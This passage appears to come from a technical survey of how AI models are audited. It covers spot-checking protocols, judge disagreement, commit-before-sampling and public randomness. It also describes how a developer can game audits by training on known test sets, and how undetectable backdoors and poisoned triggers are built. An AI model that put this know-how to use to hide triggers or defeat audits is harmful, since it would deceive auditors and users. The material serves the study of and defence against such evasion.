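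The auditor sends a short recipe for choosing random strings, and the developer generates and scores the corresponding prompts. The auditor runs the generator only for the prompts it checks, so it needs on the order of 1/g calls. In the running example, with the recipe for pairwise independent positions, the developer handles 64,000 prompts and the auditor handles 119. The generator must be deterministic given its random string, or the parties would be scoring answers to different prompts.

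The drawback is that the certificate applies only to the generated prompts. If the total variation distance between the generated and real prompt distributions is at most τ, the harm rates on the two differ by at most τ, because this distance bounds the difference in the probability of any event, including a harmful answer. With a τ of 2 percentage points, a pass that establishes a harm rate of at most 9% on generated prompts establishes a rate of at most 11% for real users. But suppose 5% of real prompts are in a language that the generator never produces. Then τ is at least 5 points, and the model could answer every one of those prompts harmfully without affecting the audit.

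Couteau and colleagues don't provide a bound on τ in their protocols. They describe finding one as a separate statistical problem that may itself take many samples or further assumptions. A generator that perfectly matches the first situation in the lower bound is wrong about the second, and an auditor needs on the order of 1/τ² real prompts to rule out this kind of error when its size is τ. A complicated distribution may require far more.

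An auditor that tests the generator for a single audit may therefore save nothing. However, the distance between generated and real prompts does not depend on the model, so one good test of a generator could support audits of many models until users' prompts change. Without such a test, the auditor can either audit the model on real prompts or do less work and audit it only on generated ones.

### From rates to fairness and calibration

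Accuracy is a single rate, like the share of harmful answers, but measuring it requires trustworthy labels. An auditor can also turn an average rating into a rate. If judges give marks from 0 to 10, the auditor picks a random whole number from 1 to 10 for each answer and counts the answer if its mark is at least that number. An answer with a mark of 7 counts with probability 7/10, so the expected share of counted answers is the average mark divided by ten.

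A rate within a group is a ratio of two rates. If C is the event that a prompt comes from the group and E is the event that the answer is harmful, then

Pr[E | C] = Pr[E and C] / Pr[C].

The four rates for demographic parity are the numerators and denominators of two such ratios, and the auditor checks an inequality between the ratios. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison among people who deserve the favourable decision, and also takes four rates. Equalized odds adds the comparison among people who do not deserve it, which brings the total to eight. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 70% turn out positive. For each assigned probability t, the auditor needs two rates, the share of cases that receive t and the share that both receive t and turn out positive. The second should be t times the first.

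One sample can be used to estimate all of these rates. In Couteau and colleagues' analysis, estimating k fixed rates with a total error probability of δ takes 8·ln(2k/δ)/g² prompts. For g = 0.05 and δ = 5%, eight rates take 18,459 prompts, compared with 11,805 for one. The parties must choose the criteria before they draw the sample.

Verifying a harm rate within a small group takes many more evaluations. Suppose a group sends 2% of the prompts, everyone knows this share, and the auditor wants the same 5-point gap for the harm rate within the group. That rate is Pr[E and C] divided by 0.02, which multiplies any error in Pr[E and C] by 50, so the gap for Pr[E and C] must shrink to 0.1 points. Under the general formulas, the developer must then run 2,500 times as many evaluations and the auditor 50 times as many.

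If the parties can see which prompts come from the group before running the model, they can avoid most of this work. The auditor collects 50 times as many prompts, about 700,000 instead of 14,023, and discards those from outside the group, so the parties evaluate about as many answers as before. If a generator can produce prompts from the group directly, the auditor doesn't need to collect the extra prompts.

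But generated data is also least reliable for small groups. Couteau and colleagues show that if a group makes up at least a share β of the generated prompts, and β is greater than τ, the group's harm rate can differ between generated and real prompts by up to 2τ/(β − τ). For a group that makes up 10% of the prompts and a τ of 2 percentage points, the bound is 50 points, so a certificate would be very weak evidence of how the model treats real members of that group. With a τ of half a point, the bound is still more than 10 points.

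The parties also have to agree on how to measure unfairness. If a model approves 2% of one group and 4% of another, the difference is only 2 points, but the first group's rate is half the second's. Couteau and colleagues treat the choice between such measures as a normative question that the mathematics does not settle.

### Judges who disagree

In simple spot checking, the auditor rejects the developer as soon as one score differs from the auditor's own. If honest judges disagree on 1% of answers, an honest developer will fail a round of 119 checks about 70% of the time. The auditor therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, but not so many that a dishonest developer can hide harmful answers.

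Couteau and colleagues describe disagreement with two numbers. The developer's and the auditor's scores, each between 0 and 1, may differ by any amount on a share ρ of prompts, and by at most γ on the rest. The average disagreement is then at most

κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ.

For yes-or-no scores, γ can be zero, and κ is the share of answers on which the judges disagree. With graded scores, if the judges disagree completely on 2% of answers and by up to 0.05 on the rest, κ is 0.069.

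The protocol certifies the rate according to the developer's judges, although the auditor can consult only its own. Suppose κ is 1% in the running example. A developer whose rate is 4% by its own scoring must pass, but the auditor's scoring may put that rate at 5%. A developer whose rate is just over 9% must fail, but the auditor's scoring may put it at only just over 8%. The disagreement takes κ off the gap at each end, which leaves

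η = g − 2κ,

or 3 points instead of 5.

The developer scores a sample and reports the total, and the parties use binary splitting to reduce this total to a claimed score a for one random prompt. The auditor then obtains its own score b, draws a threshold uniformly between 0 and 1, and records a mismatch if exactly one of the two scores reaches the threshold. This happens with probability |a − b|. For example, if a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, the probability is 0.5. For yes-or-no scores, the auditor records a mismatch exactly when the scores differ.

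For an honest developer, the expected share of mismatches in this comparison equals the average disagreement on the sample, which is at most about κ. For a dishonest developer, it is at least the difference between the average the developer claims and the average under the auditor's scoring, which is at least about g − κ. In the example, these bounds are 1% and 4%. The auditor repeats the process q times and accepts if there are at most gq/2 mismatches, a cutoff of 2.5%, halfway between the two bounds.

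For error probabilities of at most δ, Couteau and colleagues prove that the following numbers of prompts and checks suffice, before rounding up:

m = 32·ln(12/δ)/η² and q = 24g·ln(12/δ)/η².

With g = 0.05, κ = 0.01 and δ = 5%, the developer scores 194,868 answers and the auditor scores 7,308. An auditor working alone would have to distinguish a rate of at most 5% from one above 8%, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives 8,198 evaluations. At five minutes per answer, the developer's judges would work for about 16,000 hours, and the auditor's judges would save about 74 hours.

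The comparison is so poor partly because the constants are loose. By a calculation better suited to low rates, an auditor working alone needs about 800 evaluations. With the developer's help, about 300 are enough to tell a mismatch rate of 1% from one of 4% when the sample is large. The help then reduces the number of evaluations by a factor of between two and three.

The proven saving grows when the gap and the disagreement shrink together. With a gap of half a point and judges who disagree on 0.1% of answers, the formulas give 73,076 evaluations for the auditor with help and 819,751 without, an elevenfold saving. But this requires people judging harm to agree on 999 out of 1,000 answers, which seems optimistic.

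If the disagreement between judges does not shrink, no protocol can reduce the gap below a certain size. Suppose the auditor's judge calls the answers to one set of prompts harmful and those to another set harmless, and each set makes up 1% of all prompts. The developer's judge might call both sets harmful, or neither. Either way it disagrees with the auditor's judge on 1% of prompts, but the developer's two possible rates are 2 points apart. A developer in one case can behave exactly as it would in the other, so the auditor cannot tell the two cases apart. For yes-or-no scores, then, no protocol can achieve a gap smaller than 2κ, twice the disagreement rate, whatever resources the parties have. If judges disagree on 5% of answers, an audit that must accept a 4% rate cannot guarantee that it will reject rates below 14%.

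For graded scores, Couteau and colleagues also give a variant that ignores differences of up to γ. In their example, where the judges always agree to within 0.1 and η is 0.01, the auditor needs about twenty times fewer evaluations if constants are ignored, and about eight times fewer with the constants they prove. The variant brings no such improvement for yes-or-no scores. The researchers disclose that they used an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, in analysing this variant and proving the accompanying lower bounds, and that they verified the proofs themselves.

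The protocol assumes the bound on disagreement without checking it, and a developer with unusually lenient judges might violate it. The auditor's guarantee about its own scoring holds even if the bound is false. In the example, a model whose harm rate is above 8% by the auditor's judges fails with probability at least 95%. The proof uses the bound only to extend this to a guarantee about the developer's scoring. An auditor that trusts its own judges more than the developer's may care mainly about the first guarantee.

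### Random errors in the data

Disagreement between judges can also be random rather than adversarial. In *Interactive Proofs with Noisy Data* (2026), Amit, Rothblum and Goldwasser study proofs in which the prover and the verifier each see the data with random errors. The errors are persistent, so a party that looks at the same item again gets the same wrong value and cannot average the error away. The paper also covers PAC verification, Goldwasser and colleagues' framework for checking trained models. Couteau and colleagues describe the paper as concurrent with their own.

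The positive result covers every problem in NC, the class of problems that many parallel processors can solve very quickly. It requires that the honest prover sees the data without errors and that the error rate is known. Amit and colleagues show that when either condition fails, some problems have no such proof, even within NC¹, a class of problems that very shallow circuits can solve. This impossibility result depends on a standard cryptographic assumption, whereas the impossibility of closing the gap below 2κ requires none.

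Random scoring errors are easy to correct for when estimating a harm rate. If each score is flipped independently with a known probability of 1%, a true rate of 3% appears as 3.94% on average, and the auditor can calculate the true rate from the observed one. The auditor can't make this correction when the errors may fall anywhere, as in the model of Couteau and colleagues, because the same 1% of disagreements could have raised or lowered the observed rate.

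*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) constructs proofs for computations that consult an outside source, such as a human judge, and the proofs still work if a small fraction of the source's answers are wrong. The method relies on an interactive proof of proximity in which the verifier can make all its queries to the data at the end of the conversation. The method verifies only the result of a computation, so an auditor would still need a representative sample to infer from that result what users experience.

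## Keeping the model and the test data independent

The sampling bounds used so far hold only if the developer fixes its model before it learns the test prompts. If it sees the prompts first, it can train a model that behaves well on them and badly everywhere else, as Luck and colleagues did. The developer can then report its scores truthfully, and every spot check will confirm them. A zero-knowledge proof about those prompts is also valid, even if the model gives harmful answers to half of all other prompts.

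### What a developer can do with a known test set

Luck and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer on six standard data sets, including census and credit records. They assumed that the developer knew some or all of the audit set, which held at most 1,000 records, before committing to a model. In their most extreme result, accuracy fell from over 99% on the audit set to below 30% on fresh records. Fairness audits also failed. The model favoured two groups about equally often on the audit set, but on other records it favoured nearly everyone in one group and nearly no one in the other.

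Most of these models were decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple questions about it. The effect was weaker for neural networks. On employment data, their accuracy averaged 89% on the audit set and 70% on other records, and Luck and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They ran no experiments on language models. Two standard statistical tests regularly found no difference between the developer's training data and the audit data, so an auditor can't rely on such a comparison to catch the developer.

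Some links between the model and the test set are less dangerous. Suppose the developer fixes a million candidate models before the test set is drawn, then submits the one that scores best on it. The probability that the sample is misleading about at least one of them is at most a million times the probability for a single model. For a total error of 2.5%, the auditor therefore needs 8·ln(2,000,000/0.025)/0.05², or 58,233 prompts, about four times the 14,023 needed for one model.

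A developer that trains after seeing the test set is choosing among all the models it could have trained. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. The same formula requires about 35 trillion prompts for that many settings, so enlarging the test set is not a practical defence.

Luck and colleagues also examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, though they stress that the cryptography in those six is not broken. Three are vulnerable as designed, because the developer supplies the data on which the certificate depends. The other three are vulnerable if the auditor uses a public data set, which the papers proposing them suggest doing. Of the three schemes that resist the attack, one has the developer commit to its model before the client reveals the test set. Both sides also put down a deposit, and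 the developer loses its deposit if it cannot prove the promised accuracy. The other two can check how the model treats actual customers during deployment.

### Committing before the draw

The remedy is to put the steps in the right order. Luck and colleagues call their protocol commit-sample-prove:

1. The developer commits to its model.
2. The auditor then draws test inputs from the distribution D and sends them to the developer.
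3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model's score on these inputs meets the cutoff.

The developer learns the inputs in step 2, but by then it can no longer change the model. The inputs are independent of the model, so the sampling bounds apply again.

The auditor cannot reuse test inputs on a model that the developer commits to later, so it needs new inputs if a developer fails and comes back with an improved model. Public benchmarks are unsuitable because the developer had them before step 1.

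Collecting new inputs for every audit costs money, especially if they come from real users. Luck and colleagues mention two alternatives. The parties could use secure multiparty computation, which computes a joint result while each side keeps its inputs secret, so that the developer never sees the test set. Or the auditor could keep checking the model on customers' queries after its release. Luck and colleagues leave a detailed comparison to future work.

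Commit-sample-prove works only for properties that an auditor can test on fresh inputs. Differential privacy, a guarantee that a model reveals little about any one person in its training data, is harder to certify. In one of the vulnerable schemes, the developer proves that it ran a privacy-preserving training procedure correctly. But the developer still chooses the training data, and Luck and colleagues show that it can choose data that makes the real privacy much weaker than the certified level. They suggest that the people in the data could sign their own records, but they have not worked out an efficient scheme or proved one secure.

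### Which part of the guarantee is statistical

For the 3% claim, Luck and colleagues' method puts the cutoff for the sample at 6.5%, halfway between the 4% that the audit must accept and the 9% above which it must reject. By Hoeffding's inequality, 3,506 inputs limit the probability of a wrong verdict from an unlucky sample to 2.5% in either direction. Luck and colleagues' own examples use 10,000 inputs with a margin of 2 points, or 40,000 with a margin of 1 point, and both keep that probability below 0.1%.

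An auditor working alone would also have to evaluate 3,506 inputs under the same inequality, but here the developer runs the model on all of them and the auditor only checks a proof. The proof can cover the scoring only if a program scores the answers. If people score them, the developer has to reveal the answers and prove that the committed model produced them.

The definition of soundness has to allow for the unlucky samples. Luck and colleagues call their version relaxed knowledge soundness. For every efficient cheating developer, there must be an efficient program, called an extractor, that can run the developer's software and produce one of two things:

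- a model that matches the commitment and whose true rate is at most 9%, or
- two different models that match the same commitment.

The extractor must succeed with probability at least

P(accept) − κ − P(unlucky sample).

P(accept) is the probability that the developer passes the audit, and κ is the error of the zero-knowledge proof. P(unlucky sample), the probability that a model with a rate above 9% meets the cutoff, is at most 2.5% here. If a developer passes 30% of the time, the extractor must succeed with probability at least 27.5% minus κ. A developer that has no acceptable model and cannot break the commitment passes with probability at most about 2.5% plus κ.

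To prove that their protocol meets this definition, Luck and colleagues have the extractor run the developer's software on one test set and recover the model it used. The extractor then rewinds the software to the moment after the commitment and tries fresh test sets until it again recovers a model that passes. If the two models are the same, the model was fixed before the last test set was drawn at random, so a bad model would have passed only through an unlucky sample. If they differ, the developer has opened one commitment in two ways.

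The 2.5% allowance for unlucky samples is statistical, but most practical commitments are binding only if the developer's computing power is limited. A developer that could break the binding property would wait for the test inputs, build a model to do well on them, and open its commitment to that model. It would pass every time, whether the auditor drew 3,000 inputs or 3 million. Some commitments bind even a developer with unlimited computing power, but their secrecy depends on a computational assumption.

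An honest developer's chance of failing, up to 2.5% here, also affects secrecy. Luck and colleagues prove zero knowledge in the usual sense only when that probability is negligible. At 2.5%, the protocol meets only a weaker version of the definition, unless the auditor draws many more inputs.

### Drawing the test set by lottery

When an auditor draws the test set privately, other people have to trust that the draw was random and that the auditor did not leak the prompts to the developer in advance. A public random beacon, which is a source of random values that everyone can see and nobody can predict or control, removes the need for this trust. Couteau and colleagues give the example of a lottery draw and also mention the League of Entropy, a group that publishes random values at regular intervals.

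Before the lottery draw, the developer and the auditors fix the model, the prompt generator, the scoring rules, the sample size, and a rule for turning the lottery numbers into random strings for the generator. The developer can, for example, fix the model by publishing a commitment to its weights. After the draw, anyone can compute the same test set from the winning numbers.

A lottery is a good source of randomness because anyone able to rig it could profit more by doing so for other purposes than to pass an audit. But one draw may not be random enough. Six numbers out of 49 allow about 14 million outcomes, so a rich developer could generate every possible test set before committing to a model, which would take some 200 billion prompts. Combining five draws allows more than 10³⁵ outcomes, too many for any developer to generate. The developer could also commit to many models and, after the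 draw, present only the one that happens to do best on the chosen test set. The auditors therefore need to know how many commitments each developer made, so that they can enlarge the sample accordingly.

A beacon can select inputs for a generator, but it cannot collect prompts from real users. A person or organisation has to collect those after the developer commits, and everyone else has to trust the collector. Couteau and colleagues consider this a much less reasonable assumption than trust in a beacon.

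### Many criteria and many auditors

A public test set can serve for more than one claim about the same model. Suppose the parties agree on ten yes-or-no criteria before the draw, such as whether an answer is harmful, whether it is correct and whether it is useful. To estimate all ten rates within 1.25 points, with a total error probability of 2.5%, the developer needs

8·ln(2 × 10/0.025)/0.05² = 21,391 prompts,

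compared with 14,023 for one criterion. Ten separate test sets with the same joint guarantee would take 213,910 prompts. The saving is in running the model, and not necessarily in judging its answers. If every criterion needs its own human judgment, the developer's judges still have to make 213,910 of them.

The developer publishes its scores once, and any number of auditors can then spot-check them. Each auditor needs 119 checks to test a single claim. To keep the probability of missing any false claim among the ten below 5%, an auditor needs to check 210 prompts and score each one on all ten criteria. Auditors cannot choose these checks with the lottery numbers that selected the test set, because the developer knows those numbers before it reports any scores.

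If the shared test set happens to misrepresent the model, it misleads every auditor, so adding auditors does not help. The spot checks are independent, though, so at least one of 20 auditors will almost certainly catch a false report. But if the auditors do not share their results, a dishonest developer may need only one of them to pass its report. If a false report has a 5% chance of passing each audit, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20. Couteau and colleagues solve this by dividing the permitted error by the number of audits. For 20 audits, this raises the number of checks per auditor from 119 to 237.

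### Public problems with private answers

Contamination is a less deliberate form of the same failure, in which benchmark questions and answers end up in a model's training data. The usual response is to keep the benchmark private. *TRUCE* (2024) proposes that the owner of a private benchmark commit to its questions, so that developers can confirm that the evaluation used the questions auditors had examined. This stops the owner from swapping the questions, but it does not protect against a developer that has already seen them.

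Private benchmarks also require the public to trust whoever runs them. *P^4Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) instead publishes the problems and keeps only the answers private. A company whose model solves a problem submits a zero-knowledge proof that its answer is correct. Anyone can check the proof without learning the answer, which could otherwise leak into later training data.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on discrete logarithm problems and Boolean satisfiability problems. In the latter, the solver has to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Solutions to both can be hard to find but easy for a program to check. The researchers report that the benchmark distinguished stronger models from weaker ones and that producing and checking the proofs was practical.

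The approach does not work for the 3% claim, because no simple program can confirm that an answer is harmless. Even for mathematical problems, a proof that an answer is correct does not show that a language model found it. A company could find the answer with ordinary software for solving logical formulas, or train its model on solutions from that software. To rule this out, the company would have to commit to a particular model, receive new problems only afterwards, and prove that the model produced the answers.

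### Models that change after the audit

Even a harmless update to the model requires a new certificate, because the auditor can't know that it is harmless. The developer has seen the old test set, so the new audit needs a newly drawn one. With a beacon, the draw takes little effort, but the developer has to repeat its evaluations. For ten criteria and monthly updates, this means running more than 250,000 prompts a year.

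A developer may also switch models without telling anyone. Requiring a proof with each answer that the committed model produced it, as in the insurance example, prevents this unless the developer can break the cryptography. The auditor can sign the commitment so that customers know which model passed.

The commitment has to cover everything that affects the answers. A chatbot's behaviour depends on its weights, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, and any filters applied to its output. If the developer commits only to the weights, it can change the instructions or filters after the audit.

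Customers may not need to check every answer. If a developer uses another model for 1% of its answers, checking 299 randomly chosen answers detects this with 95% probability. The developer must give its answers before it learns which ones customers will check, and it must be able to produce a proof for any of them on request.

Such proofs are still difficult to produce for large language models. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the computation into layers, proves each one separately and links the proofs with commitments. Its measurements cover only small components, and its figures for a model the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, are projections. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes proofs about a committed checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). It describes efficient audits of this kind of language-model training results as largely an open problem.

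Auditors can also choose questions that limit what an owner can gain by altering its model. Couteau and colleagues cite Yan and Zhang (2022) and Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) on how well audits withstand such manipulation. They describe connecting this research to their own protocols as one of the most important directions for future work.

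## What tests and weights cannot show about rare behaviour

Even with a committed model and freshly drawn prompts, an audit certifies only an average. Suppose the developer has built its model to give a harmful answer whenever a prompt ends with a secret code of 64 random bits. Suppose also that an ordinary prompt has a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance of ending with that code, or about one in 18 billion billion. This rule then changes the harm rate by at most 2⁻⁶⁴. The auditor would still be right to certify the 3% claim, but anyone who knows the code can get a harmful answer at any time.

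A hidden rule of this kind is a backdoor, and an input that activates it is a trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give the example of a tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The model is right 90% of the time, as promised, but the supplier may have built in a secret list of people whose returns always pass. Or the supplier may know how to rewrite the address on any return, such as changing "East 64th Street" to "E 64th St.", so that the model approves it. It could then sell this service to tax evaders.

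### Averages and single inputs

An average-case guarantee limits how often a model fails on inputs drawn from a distribution. A worst-case guarantee covers every input. For the harm example, with the scoring rule φ from before, the two are

- average case: Pr[φ(X, M(X)) = 1] ≤ 9%, with X drawn from D, which is the most that a pass on the 3% claim establishes;
- worst case: φ(x, M(x)) = 0 for every input x.

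The guarantee an auditor needs depends on who chooses the inputs. If a billion ordinary prompts arrive each day, the 64-bit code will appear by chance about once in 50 million years, so an average-case guarantee is good enough. It is not enough if one of the users knows the code, because that user may enter it on the first day.

### The limit on testing

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs. The probability that n independent tests show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−pn). After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the largest value for which such a clean record still has a probability of at least 5%:

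(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

For example, if none of 14,023 answers reveals another user's personal data, the auditor can conclude that the model reveals such data less than about once in 4,700 answers. A service that handles a billion prompts a day could still leak data more than 200,000 times a day.

That calculation also assumes the auditor trusts all 14,023 scores. Spot checking works well for the 3% claim but gives little protection here, because the developer can hide a single leak by falsifying one score. The chance that 119 random checks would include that score is below 1%.

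The auditor needs about 3 × 2⁶⁴ tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs on one input in 2⁶⁴. At a million tests a second, this would take about 1.75 million years. A billion tests would have about a one in 18 billion chance of finding the behaviour.

More computing power for analysing the results would not help, because the model with the backdoor and the same model without it give identical answers unless a test hits the trigger. The total variation distance between the auditor's views in the two cases is at most n/2⁶⁴. Choosing the prompts cleverly would not help either if the auditor knows nothing about the code, because each prompt tries at most one of the 2⁶⁴ possible codes and a miss rules out only that one.

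### What an efficient auditor can learn from the weights

An auditor with the weights can look for a hidden rule directly instead of waiting for a test to trigger it. With unlimited computing power, the auditor could also run the model on every possible prompt up to some length, but no real auditor can do this.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that there are backdoors no efficient auditor can detect. Their first result applies to auditors who can only send inputs and read answers. A dishonest trainer can modify any classifier so that a slight change to any input, made with a secret key, changes the classifier's decision. Without the key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the modified classifier differs from the original. Even someone who has seen many altered inputs cannot make a new one without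 the key. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.

Their second result covers an auditor who has the weights and the training data. For two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer, no efficient program can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. This depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. One of them concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers also use lattice problems to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

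These results make it hard to certify that a model is robust, meaning that small changes to an input never wrongly change its decision. Suppose an efficient procedure approved robust models and rejected models in which every input has a harmful small change. If a training method produces robust models and someone can backdoor it undetectably, the procedure would distinguish the honest models from the backdoored ones, which is impossible if the backdoor is undetectable. The argument applies to any future training method that allows such a backdoor.

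The undetectability here is computational. An auditor with unlimited computing power, or one that could solve the underlying problem, might still find the backdoor.

### Backdoors that leave almost no statistical trace

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed that limitation for a particular class of deep networks, in which the first layer maps N input numbers to m numbers, where m is smaller than N. They prove that any efficient training method that produces such networks has a dishonest version with two properties.

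- For every test of the full weights, however long it runs, the probabilities that the test flags a tampered model and an honest one differ by at most ε, where ε is about √(m/N).
- For any input, the trainer can produce a different input to which the model gives almost the same output. No efficient program without the trainer's secret can find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close, except with negligible probability, if certain lattice problems are hard.

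The first property is unconditional. If a model is equally likely to be honest or tampered with, an auditor that reads all its weights correctly guesses which it is with probability at most (1 + ε)/2, or 52.5% when ε is 5%. With a million input numbers (N) and m equal to a thousand, √(m/N) is about 0.03, although the full bound also contains a constant and a logarithmic factor.

The second property is computational, because an outsider with unlimited computing power could find the trainer's pairs by trying all possibilities. Tampered models always contain such pairs, and at least a fraction 1 − ε of honest models must contain them too, because otherwise searching for pairs would be a test that beats the bound. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the trainer cheated by finding a pair, since a dishonest trainer differs from an honest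 one mainly in knowing where a pair is.

The bound on ε is nearly the best possible, because Bogdanov and colleagues give a quick test, based on the sum of the squared weights in the first layer, that achieves an advantage on the order of √(m/N). The test gives only weak evidence about one model, but if a developer tampered with every model it trained, an auditor could detect this by combining results from on the order of N/m independently trained models, or thousands in the example above.

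The table compares the results.

| | Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, answers only | Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, with weights | Bogdanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Deep networks that meet three conditions |
| Who cannot detect the backdoor | Efficient auditors | Efficient auditors | Any auditor, apart from an advantage of ε |
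| What the trainer can do | Change the decision on any input by altering it slightly | Change the decision on any input by altering it slightly | Find, for any input, a different one with almost the same output |

The newer backdoor is harder to detect but gives a different and perhaps less useful kind of control. It could make an image-matching system treat two different pictures as nearly identical. But the theorem does not give the trainer a code that produces a chosen output, so it does not show that a developer could hide the 64-bit rule from someone who reads the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues do prove that outsiders cannot match the trainer's power. The 2022 paper did not analyse whether outsiders could do so, and in one of its constructions an outsider can efficiently find stronger examples than the backdoor provides.

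### How far the three conditions describe deployed models

The theorem requires that:

1. the first layer is a matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution, which compresses the input and stays frozen during training;
2. the remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances between their inputs too much;
3. the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

The third condition is the easiest to meet, because text is discrete and digital images usually store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255.

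The first condition fits learning from random features, an established method, but large language models usually don't meet it. They usually learn their first layer, which gives each word or word fragment its own list of numbers. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that their result extends to other compressing matrices but have not proved it.

The second condition excludes many ordinary networks. A later layer that compresses its input sends some different inputs to the same output, reducing the distance between them to zero. A classifier that sorts pictures into ten categories will usually need such a layer. The common ReLU function, which replaces every negative number with zero, is excluded for the same reason, though the leaky ReLU variant is allowed.

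To meet the conditions, the researchers built a small model that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers. A simple classifier using these lists identified the type of clothing about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. But the model's first layer reduced 784 numbers to 256, which makes √(m/N) 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little secrecy at this size. The researchers leave a precise estimate for real parameters to future work.

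In separate tests on a single layer, the planted pairs were roughly a billion times closer together than any that several standard algorithms found. The theorem does not cover backdoors this strong. An auditor with unlimited computing power could detect them, but Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient auditors could not.

The theorem refutes the general claim that an auditor with all the weights and enough computing power can always tell whether someone tampered with a model. It doesn't show that today's chatbots contain undetectable backdoors, or that they could.

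An auditor that gets involved before training can also try to prevent tampering with the random numbers used in training. The dishonest trainer changes only these numbers in this theorem and in the 2022 results that cover the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the auditor could supply the numbers, that the trainer could prove it drew them properly, or that several servers could generate them jointly. The trainer would also have to prove that it followed the agreed procedure, which takes considerably more work than the training. The approach suits a company that rents out computing power better than one that customers pay for its expertise.

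### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some methods remove backdoors without detecting them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare these methods to handwashing, which removes germs without any need to see them and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results. Each of the three calls is wrong about 15% of the time, so the final answer is right more than half the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program is always wrong when asked to add x and y directly.

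Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply the same idea to models that predict a number. Suppose the correct predictions are close to a linear function of N inputs, and typical inputs are spread evenly over a known region. To get a safe prediction for an input x*, the user:

1. picks two random points on a straight line with x*, in such a way that each point on its own is evenly distributed over the region;
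2. asks the model for its predictions at both points and extends the line through them to x*;
3. repeats this several times and takes the median.

The supplier may have corrupted the prediction at an input x* and at every input near it. But corrupting most predictions would make the model inaccurate on average, which the user can detect with a modest number of random samples. This gives a worst-case guarantee that for every x*, even one an attacker chose, the prediction is within a stated margin of a clean model's prediction, except with negligible probability.

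This guarantee doesn't depend on computational hardness. The number of queries to the model does not grow with N, whereas learning the linear function from scratch takes a number of labelled examples proportional to N. However, the method can magnify the model's ordinary errors by a factor proportional to N. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also have methods for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

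The security of all these methods rests on an assumption about the correct answers, not about the supplier. The linear method has no guarantee if the true relationship is not close to linear. The correct response to a free-form prompt is unlikely to follow such a simple formula, so the methods cannot yet clean the chatbot in the 3% example. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real systems.

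Randomised smoothing, a better-known defence, averages the model's answers over inputs close to x*. It can work against small changes that an outsider makes to an input, but a dishonest supplier can corrupt the model's answers on all of those inputs without noticeably changing its average accuracy.

### Defending when the input arrives

An auditor who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a trigger when someone uses it. In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study a game in which the defender sees the model and one input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. The attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, and the backdoored model may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

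With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is small compared with one over the VC dimension, a measure of the model class's richness. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers and has them vote on the answer to the given input. A small sample is unlikely to include an input on which the backdoor changed the answer.

Efficient defenders do worse. Christiano and colleagues show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can defend the class of all polynomial-size circuits. But for small decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, a defender needs only about as much time as it takes to run one tree.

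A defender may also be able to answer a malicious input well without recognising it. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) compare detecting inputs designed to fool a model with mitigating them, which means answering them correctly anyway. For classification, they prove that a defender can detect such inputs if and only if it can mitigate them. For generative tasks, where an input has many acceptable answers, they construct a case, under several cryptographic assumptions, in which a defender can mitigate such inputs but cannot detect them.

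Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, construct a generative task for which a defender that does extra computation after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model limited to much less computation. The result also rests on cryptographic assumptions. An audit of the weights alone could therefore underrate a system that does extra computation on each query.

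### Backdoors from poisoned data

Sometimes an outsider slips bad examples into an honest developer's training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker limited to this method cannot keep the trigger rule secret the way a cryptographer keeps a key secret.

Suppose an attacker can influence a model only through the labels of m training examples, which show the model when to misbehave. If training on them produces a model that recognises new triggers, the training procedure has learned the trigger rule from m examples. A defender with m labelled examples of its own can run the same procedure to get a model that also recognises the triggers. It follows that if no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker cannot install it by poisoning.

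Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of rule that depend on a secret key. The attacker's and defender's success rose together as the number of examples grew when the rules were easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when the rules were designed to be hard to learn.

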